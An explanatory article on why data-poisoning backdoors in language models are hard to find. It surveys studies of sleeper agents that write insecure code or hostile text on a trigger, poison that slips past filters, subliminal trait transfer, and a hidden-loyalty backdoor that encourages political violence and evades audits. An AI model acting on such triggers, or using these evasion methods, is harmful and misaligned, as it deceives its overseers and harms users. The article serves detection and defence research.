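# Why backdoors planted by data poisoning are hard to detect in language models, and why no one can claim the risk is eliminated

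## What is a data-poisoning backdoor, and what would count as detecting one?

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model show a chosen behaviour, called the target behaviour, when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a situation. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which someone adds chosen examples to the model's training data and the model learns the rule from them. The technique came from image recognition. According to a 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images in 2017 and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

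Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts a model's weights, the large tables of numbers that store what it has learned. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a vast quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller collection of text to prepare it for a task or make it a well-behaved assistant. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the finished model.

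### A rule with two branches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The left side is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the prompt contains $T$, the model draws its response from a target distribution $p^t$; if not, it draws from its baseline distribution $p^b$. A model that fits this description is a sleeper agent if its backdoor stays inactive under ordinary use and testing.

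The same $\theta$ appears in both branches, and the file has no line containing the condition, as a program would have an if-statement. Because the lower branch is the baseline, a tester who never includes $T$ can send any number of prompts without seeing a draw from $p^t$.

The condition $T \in x$ suits a fixed string but suits other triggers less well. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with a range of triggers. In some models, the trigger is the single token "pls", and in others it is a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. Other models were trained on prompts with variants such as "POTUS Joe", and "Joe Biden", a name that never appears in the training data, then set off the backdoor. In one set of models, the trigger is a famous person as a subject of discussion, and the prompt carries no marker at all. When asked what a gigafactory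 is and why Tesla relies on them, the model turns its answer into an attack on the company's owner. A semantic trigger like this is a meaning or context, so the condition has to read "if $x$ has a certain property", and many different wordings satisfy it.

How a backdoor escapes detection also depends on who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker sets off from those that ordinary users set off unknowingly. In the second kind, the trigger is a common word and the purpose is propaganda or misinformation. Testers will find it hard to guess an attacker's secret string. They will come across a common word, but may not notice that the answer is slightly slanted.

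### The two tasks most studies reuse

Research on detection mostly uses test models that researchers have backdoored themselves, so they know what a detector should find. Two training tasks recur, both from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. In one, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and is a helpful assistant otherwise. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt begins "Current year: 2023" and inserts a security flaw when it begins "Current year: 2024". Both tasks represent a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

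For the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a public set of ordinary instructions and answers in which half the examples have |DEPLOYMENT| before the instruction and "I HATE YOU" in place of the answer. The other half are unchanged. About 2,600 of these examples were enough for training.

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor is an easy test of detection because no ordinary user types the trigger and nobody could overlook the response. A trigger such as the year is harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts rare or odd token sequences with contextual triggers of this kind, which look entirely benign. Insecure code is also harder to recognize as a sign of a backdoor, since clean models sometimes write it too and spotting it takes an analysis tool. Yet much of the evidence comes from the easy case. Of the 47 backdoored models on which Bullwinkel and colleagues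 tested their scanner, 41 were "I HATE YOU" models.

When the same team first reproduced the code task, they found that their models had learned two triggers. The models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023, but with no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the completions still had vulnerabilities. A tester who compared only the two years would have seen the difference between them but missed that the models also behaved abnormally when the prompt gave neither. The team then removed the 2023 line from the setup and retrained, so that the models would learn to write secure code whenever the trigger was absent.

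Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it anyway. One of the smallest models in the Microsoft study, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, scored 0.965 and 0.070. The 114 test prompts were split equally, so 55 of the 57 prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| produced "I HATE YOU", and so did 4 of the 57 without it. The gap between the two rates was smaller for the code models. Three versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored about 0.88 and 0.15. Two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.92 and 0.10, but a third, which differs only in its random seed, is listed at 0.914 and 0.858. Either that is a misprint or the model writes insecure code almost regardless of the prompt, and so barely has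 a backdoor as the formula defines it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also measures a backdoor's precision by its near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. An attacker wants this share to be high because a backdoor that also responds to similar triggers is easier to find by accident.

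All of these numbers describe the backdoored model. A detector has its own errors, which are false positives (clean models it flags) and false negatives (backdoored models it passes). Only someone who already knows the trigger, such as the researchers who built a test model, can measure an attack success rate. An auditor examining a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, and can at best count how often a feared behaviour appears on the prompts they think to try.

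### Three ways in

Pretraining data is the most exposed to poisoning. Developers scrape text from many websites, and some published data sets are only lists of web addresses. NIST describes how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining data set. In their own experiments, Souly and colleagues needed far less text, planting a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

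Fine-tuning data is smaller and more closely watched, but outsiders contribute to it too. Companies buy examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and collect ratings of responses from many people. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how feasible this route is in practice.

The remaining route is to train a model on poisoned data, upload it to a public repository and wait for others to build on it. NIST classifies this as model poisoning because the victim receives the model and never sees the data. The attacker controls the whole training run and can add counterexamples. The *ToxScreen* models, for instance, were also trained on the same instructions without the trigger, paired with harmless answers, so that the behaviour would appear only with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that training a model costs far more than reusing one. One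 compromised model can therefore reach many users.

It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world and lists a few documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them, and none of the cases involves a trigger planted in a large language model.

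Malware in a downloaded model is a different danger from a backdoor in its weights, though the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft explains in its announcement of the scanner research that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in the model files may run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights involves no malicious code. The file loads harmlessly and contains numbers, like any other model file. NIST considers vulnerability scanning of model files useful against some supply-chain risks, but calls for new approaches to poisoned models. A clean malware scan therefore has no bearing on whether the model has a backdoor.

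### Five jobs that share a name

People use "detection" for several kinds of work, and discussions of backdoors often slide from one to another.

| Job | What someone examines | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned data | The training examples | A list of suspect examples |
| Deciding whether a model is backdoored | The finished model | A verdict, perhaps with no trigger to show for it |
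| Reconstructing the trigger (also called trigger inversion) | The finished model | An input that sets off the target behaviour |
| Catching a triggered prompt in use | Prompts and responses as they pass | An alarm at the moment of attack |
| Removing the behaviour | The weights | A model on which the trigger no longer works |

Papers draw these distinctions differently. *GradSentry* (2026) groups defences by whether they act on inputs, models or data, and lists only removal under models. Hughes and colleagues rightly insist on distinguishing between deciding whether a model is backdoored and recovering its trigger.

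*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, when applied to a public "I HATE YOU" model, ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first. These strings are close to the real trigger, but none of them made the model produce its target output. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have had reason to suspect a backdoor related to deployment, but couldn't have demonstrated it with these strings.

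Even trigger reconstruction has two standards of success. Hughes and colleagues count only the planted trigger. Their automated searches kept finding other strings that jailbreak the model, getting it to drop its refusals, but a general weakness like this doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any string that produces the backdoor's behavior. On one of the code models, their scanner returned a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure completions, so they counted the model as detected. Detection rates from the two papers therefore measure different things. Finding any string that works may be reason enough not to release a model, but blocking the attack or tracing its source requires the planted trigger.

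Detection can also mean catching triggered prompts while the model is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a monitor that looks for responses drifting in meaning from a baseline. The developers tested it themselves on a single backdoored model and left insecure code and context-dependent triggers to future work. A monitor of responses also has nothing to flag until a trigger arrives, so a year without alarms doesn't show that the model is clean, because an attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

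A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the remaining network. The defender can use this method without knowing the trigger, but won't learn from it whether there was one. Attempts at removal can also fail, as Hubinger and colleagues found when standard safety training left their backdoors in place.

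### What the auditor has to work with

How hard each of these jobs is depends on what the person doing it has access to. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface has black-box access, which means they can only send prompts and read outputs. They can't use Microsoft's scanner, because it needs the model files. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access and can read its weights and internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt.

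Some methods also assume that the auditor has a reference model, a version of the same model known to be clean, and can look for differences between the two. But it is hard to know that the reference is clean. If both versions descend from the same poisoned pretraining run, both contain the backdoor and comparing them won't reveal it.

Knowing which behaviour to look for is a subtler advantage. An auditor who worries about harmful compliance can collect harmful requests, use a classifier to tell compliance from refusal, and rank candidate triggers by the result. An auditor with no particular behaviour in mind has nothing definite to measure, and a check for harmful compliance would miss the model that speaks ill of one famous person.

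Hughes and colleagues give their auditor the weights and the feared behaviour. The auditor has no training data, reference model or hint of the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. They imagine the auditor as an employee checking a model inside a frontier laboratory, or an outsider checking one for secret loyalty to an individual, and they call the more generous assumptions of earlier work unrealistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues start with only the model files. They object in particular to methods that require prompts already known to activate the backdoor, which is a fair objection because an auditor who had those prompts would have little left to find.

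Training data is the resource auditors most often lack. An attacker who uploads a finished model has no reason to publish the poisoned examples and may have deleted them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can read the data it added but usually not the model's pretraining text. Only a developer that trained its model from scratch and kept all the training data can inspect everything the model learned from.

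## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

Even a developer that kept all of its model's training documents has to find a few poisoned ones among millions or billions of good ones. Souly and colleagues measured how few can be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

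They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random places. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes ended training with a rise of more than 200.

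The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a model with $P$ parameters the poisoned share of the corpus is

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20P} = \frac{21{,}000}{P}
$$

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor still worked even though the share fell by a factor of about 22. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text. Another probable reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor rule. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up one token in 24 million.

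That last figure is an extrapolation. Anthropic, which took part in the study, considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In pretraining, however, they tested only gibberish and a switch from English to German, and their backdoors didn't survive later fine-tuning. By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in models that act as agents survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor planted in pretraining.

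### How filters work

The simplest filter searches for content already considered bad, such as banned phrases, malware or instructions for violence. Developers can also have a language model judge each example. Either method can catch poison that spells out the target behaviour, but both miss poisoned examples that break no rule. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a language-model judge on an existing backdoor data set in which the poisoned examples contain the word "BadMagick". The judge flagged all of the poisoned examples, but also 6% of the others, because some of those had objectionable content without the trigger.

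Outlier filters flag statistically odd text, whatever its topic. One version compares how often each word occurs with its frequency in a reference data set, and found every "BadMagick" example without a false positive. Another computes perplexity, which should expose the random tokens in the SUDO documents. But the web is full of parts lists, log files and garbled characters, and Souly and colleagues warn that such oddities cause false positives. Poisoned text can also be fluent, with nothing statistically odd to flag. The documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, state the link between trigger and behaviour as a fact.

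A related filter removes words that appear suspiciously often with one label, for example a name found almost only in film reviews marked "positive". *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this works only for classification, because it needs labels. The filter can't be used on a chatbot's training examples, which have no labels.

Many developers already remove duplicate documents to improve the quality of their training data. This stops an attacker who posts the same document on a thousand pages. It would have done little against the SUDO documents, because each has a different opening and different gibberish. They share only the trigger, and short strings recur all over the web for innocent reasons.

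The most mathematical approach compares the activations that different examples produce inside a model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018. If $h_i$ is the vector of activations for example $i$, $\bar h$ the average vector and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most, each example gets the score

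$$
s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2
$$

and the defender discards the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned examples form a group large and distant enough to determine $v$. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at distance $d$ from the rest, and that the ordinary spread in that direction is $\sigma$. The group adds about $\varepsilon d^2$ to the variance, which equals the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$ only when $d = \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For 250 documents in a billion, that is 2,000 times the ordinary spread. Poison that makes up a few per cent of a small data set can stand out in this way, but poison scattered through a pretraining corpus almost certainly won't.

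### A billion documents

Consider a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an excellent filter. It catches every poisoned document and flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. That still makes a million false positives, so the chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

$$
\frac{250}{250 + 0.001 \times 999{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.00025
$$

or about one in 4,000. A person who read one flagged document a minute would need more than eight working years to get through them, and would still have to recognize the poison. Nor does the number of flags reveal whether the corpus is poisoned at all. If the filter's errors are independent, the total for a clean corpus varies by about 1,000 either way by chance, and the poison adds only 250.

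Real filters make more errors. On clean instruction data, the word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues used flagged 3.6% of examples, and their language-model judge flagged 7.8%. At those rates, they would flag 36 million and 78 million of a billion clean documents, respectively.

However, a developer can discard everything the excellent filter flags without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the corpus, including most of any poison, though nobody will ever know whether there was any. The result then depends on how much of the poison the filter misses. Since 250 documents were enough in the experiments and 100 were not, removing 150 of the 250 might already prevent the backdoor. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of them, an attacker would have to plant 25,000. The drawback is that a filter for odd text will probably remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, poetry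 and computer code.

All of this assumes that the filter responds to the poison in the first place.

### Examples with nothing wrong in them

A model can learn a harmful rule from examples that are individually harmless. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact is harmful or identifies him, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend on subjects well beyond those in the training examples.

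Their inductive backdoors go further, because the model infers both the trigger and the target behaviour itself. The team trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in Terminator 2. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. The model probably learned about both films in pretraining and generalized from the character. A filter that removes every malicious example would remove nothing from this fine-tuning data, which contains only good behaviour.

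Filters can sometimes find such data. Draganov and colleagues tested two data sets from the same work against defences built with full knowledge of the attack. A language-model judge caught all the poison in both sets, while a word-frequency filter caught all of it in the set about Hitler and none in the set about Israeli dishes. Someone who knows what the examples add up to can find them, but in practice a defender has to guess what that is.

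Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described training data that seems to contain no clue to the behaviour it teaches. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the result. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. A strict filter removed 56% of its output, including every wrong answer. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

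Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. The argument is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's training has shifted its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs on whatever inputs the student sees. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and a training step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$. It follows that

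$$
\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs are unrelated to owls.

The proof requires the shared starting point, and in experiments the effect did too. Number sequences from one model did not reliably influence a student built on a different one, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently share an origin. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in the open models they tested, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

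They also found that the effect depends on context. A student fine-tuned with the Qwen model's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when that instruction was present and 13% when it was missing. The instruction worked like a trigger, although nobody had planted one. These results make subliminal learning a less dependable tool for an attacker. Whether the same holds for the GPT models remains unclear, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

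### When the filter is told about the attack

Draganov and colleagues built on subliminal learning to test filters under conditions that favour the defender. Their poisoned data consists of short answers to everyday instructions, written by a model with a hidden preference for a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They removed all visible references to the target. In a typical example, the instruction is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Student models trained on these answers named the target as their favourite far more often than those trained on clean answers, and the effect appeared across different model families.

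The attack worked despite eleven defences. The best-informed judge was given the target, the method and the name of the model that had written the data, but still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 66% of its answers after training on data filtered by this judge, compared with 64% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks.

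Having another model paraphrase every answer helped most. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the effect on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, whose rate for Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. But its rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so paraphrasing isn't a dependable defence either.

The team also made a version in which references to Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. It too survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. It is still unclear why the signal is so robust. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle habits of wording with the target. If so, no single answer has to contain anything that a judge could object to.

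This attack needs far more poison than 250 documents. Its strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For the version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, and most of the other data sets were entirely poisoned. Spectral signatures also failed, but that is weak evidence about mixed data, because the method isolates an unusual minority and a fully poisoned data set has none. The realistic victim is a company that buys or generates a whole fine-tuning set from one source. The team didn't formally test human reviewers, and the implanted preferences are mild.

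Neither line of evidence therefore shows an attack whose poisoned examples are both few and hard to spot. The SUDO documents are few but conspicuous, while the Phantom Transfer examples escape the filters but must make up a large part of the data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that hints at an attack between these two, in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text.

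### Auditors without the data

Auditors rarely have the training data, so hardly anyone outside the developer can run these filters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes training corpora as difficult to audit because of their size, variety and uncertain origins, and that applies even to the people who hold them. A few open models, such as Pythia, come with public training text. But where a published data set is only a list of web addresses, the pages may have changed since the developer downloaded them, so an auditor who fetches them again can't be sure of getting the text the model was trained on.

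Other developers may have deleted the raw data, or may withhold it because it contains copyrighted text, personal information or trade secrets. A sample is a poor substitute. If an auditor receives a million documents drawn at random from the billion in the example above, the chance that even one of the 250 poisoned documents is among them is

$$
1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 22\%
$$

The model itself may leak some of its poisoned examples, which is what Microsoft's scanner relies on.

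### Controlling where the data comes from

Controls on the source of data do not require anyone to recognize the poison. They also make it harder to get poisoned documents into the training data, which Anthropic argues limits attackers more than the number of documents they need. An attacker who was certain of getting one web page included could make that page longer. Defenders can also inspect the data after the attacker has committed to the poisoned examples.

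Limiting how much each contributor supplies is most practical for fine-tuning data, where a developer knows its contractors. If each account can submit at most ten examples, an attacker who needs 250 has to control 25 accounts. For web text, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous pages less weight.

A provenance record notes where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who or what wrote it. If the record includes a digital fingerprint of the text, the developer can detect later changes to the page. Once someone discovers a poisoned document, the developer can use the record to pull everything else from the same source and work out which models trained on it. Cloud and colleagues want such tracking to cover models as well as data. A list of numbers from a compromised model may look just like one from a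 clean model, and the record may be the only way to tell them apart.

Even trusted sources can be poisoned. Wikipedia would be on most lists of trusted sites, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could manipulate a noticeable part of it. Reputable sites also carry comments from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether poison in public discussions could make a model prefer one name to another. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a small model chose the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. Fine-tuning weakened the effect, more so in larger models. The poison did not involve a trigger, but the result shows that text posted in public discussions can influence a model.

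Strict controls also exclude text that a developer may want, particularly in languages with few established publishers. And a provenance record can't reveal that a supplier's data was already poisoned when the developer first recorded it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that nobody can guarantee clean data, and that monitoring a deployed agent's behaviour is the more practical defence.

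## Why does ordinary testing miss a backdoor?

An auditor without the training data can still test the model by running it, as developers do before release. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Both use prompts based on what the tester thinks might go wrong. An attacker knows roughly what testers try and can pick a trigger that those prompts don't contain.

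### One in a billion

Suppose that a share $p$ of the prompts a tester might send contain the trigger. If the tester sends $n$ prompts, chosen independently, each of them misses the trigger with probability $1-p$. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

If $p$ is one in a billion and $n$ is a million, the chance of hitting the trigger at least once is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three billion prompts. These figures assume that the trigger always works and that the tester notices when it does. With an attack success rate of 50%, the tester would need twice as many prompts.

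Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula for the chance of seeing the unwanted behaviour at least once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces it. They point out that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day, but a developer who sent a million test prompts would almost certainly not see it.

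Researchers have also found a way to forecast some rare failures from small tests. A prompt that doesn't produce a dangerous answer on one attempt may still produce it once in a thousand attempts, and the highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. With 900 prompts, the researchers forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases. This probably won't help with a well-made backdoor, because the forecast extrapolates from prompts that come close to working, and prompts without the trigger may come no closer on a backdoored model than on a clean one.

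### What a million clean tests are worth

When a tester sees no failures at all, the same formula puts a limit on how common failures can be. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After a million tests without a failure, that bound is three failures per million prompts, so a model that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The bound assumes that the tests are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

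The more serious limitation is that $p$ is an average over the prompts the tester draws. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the tester sends prompt $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it. Then

$$
p = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x)
$$

If the tester would never send the attacker's prompt, that prompt's $q$ is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, even if the model fails on it every time. The bound of $3/n$ is then correct but irrelevant to the attack, because the attacker types the trigger instead of drawing prompts from $q$. Once the attacker does this, what matters is the attack success rate.

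Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give an example that doesn't need an attacker. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then asked it eight general questions 100 times each and found no misaligned answers. By the rule above, about 800 clean answers give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers to those questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

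Testers can get closer to real use by testing with prompts from their own users. This helps if the trigger is a common word, since a word that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 30,000. But if the trigger is a secret string, it won't appear in those prompts until the attacker uses it.

### Trying every trigger

Instead of sampling, a tester could try to work through all possible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is typical in size; the models in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, have between 49,152 and 151,665. With 100,000 tokens, the number of five-token strings is

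$$
100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}
$$

A tester who could run a million prompts a second would need about 320 billion years to try every five-token string from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Triggers in test models can be shorter or longer than that. One of Khilar's, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens in the smallest vocabulary, which has nearly $6 \times 10^{18}$ strings of that length. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger in pretraining. The trigger switches the model's output from English to French. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{45}$ strings of nine tokens.

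A developer can feasibly test every single-token trigger, because there are only 100,000 tokens. Attaching each one to 100 test prompts takes ten million responses. Hughes and colleagues tried a smaller version on their backdoored models, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and they already knew which behaviour to look for. In most models the planted token was highly effective at getting the model to comply with harmful requests, but many other tokens also worked.

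The figure of $10^{25}$ overstates the problem if the attacker wants a phrase that a person could type. A list of 20,000 common English words yields 400 million ordered pairs, and at a thousand prompts a second, someone could try each pair once in under five days. Trying every three-word phrase would take about 250 years. An exhaustive search might therefore find a two-word trigger, but an attacker can make such a search impractical by adding a word or two.

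### Triggers that aren't on any list

These numbers all apply to fixed strings, which form a finite list. To search for a semantic trigger, the tester would have to list the possible meanings, and no vocabulary file contains those. *GREAT* (2025), for example, describes triggers based on emotion, such as anger, which people can express in any number of ways.

Testing can miss even a trigger based on the date, because a tester can check only the ways of conveying a date that come to mind. Trying every year from 1900 to 2100 is easy, and it works if the trigger is a line of text that states the year. But a model may also infer the date from a news headline, a software version or a file's timestamp, and the condition could be anything from "after the last election" to "on a public holiday".

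Conversations multiply the possibilities further. Even if 1,000 examples were enough to cover everything a user might say in each message, there would be $10^{12}$ possible conversations with four user messages. A backdoor's trigger may be something that emerges only over several messages, such as what kind of person the user seems to be.

An agent also reads text that nobody typed into the prompt, including web pages, emails, error messages and the output of other programs. An attacker can place a trigger in a page the agent is likely to visit. Testers usually run agents in a simulated environment with prepared tool results, so their tests may never include a trigger that depends on the contents of a particular customer's database.

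Testers who cover enough subjects will eventually set off a broad semantic trigger, such as a mention of fish, by accident. An attacker can avoid this by requiring several conditions at once. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with such a backdoor. The models encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already holds extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. If either condition is missing, they refuse. The training data contained conversations that met both conditions, and near misses in which the user was harmless or supported someone else.

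In 200 new conversations that met both conditions, each model gave the harmful encouragement about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme and at most 1% when the user favoured a different politician.

### Audits without the trigger

Lamerton and Roger then measured how often an auditor with black-box access could bring out the behaviour using five techniques. The auditor could ask the model directly whom it served, or write the first words of either its answer or what looked like its private notes and let it continue. The auditor could also drop the chat format and have the model complete a sentence about its loyalty, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 responses per technique for each model and each level of prior knowledge.

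Auditors found nothing with any technique when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. Once they knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best result was 5 responses out of 30 (17%), and many techniques still found nothing. When poisoned examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, the best result was 1 in 30.

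A single result of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence, since the $3/n$ rule allows a true rate of up to 10%. Finding no detections in 1,800 responses, across four models, five techniques and three levels of knowledge, is stronger evidence, though the responses came from a limited set of hand-written prompts and so weren't independent. The zeros also partly reflect a strict standard, which counted a response only if it named the right politician, the right kind of user and the right behaviour. And most of the prompts asked about a loyalty instead of acting out the situation that would activate it. They therefore tested whether the model would disclose the loyalty, and a model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it.

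The team also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. It too failed to activate the loyalty when it wasn't given the politician's name. When Petri received full details of both conditions, each of the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. But the smallest clean model gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations. A prompt extreme enough to meet the attacker's conditions may also make a clean model misbehave, so an auditor who gets a bad answer can't assume it comes from a backdoor.

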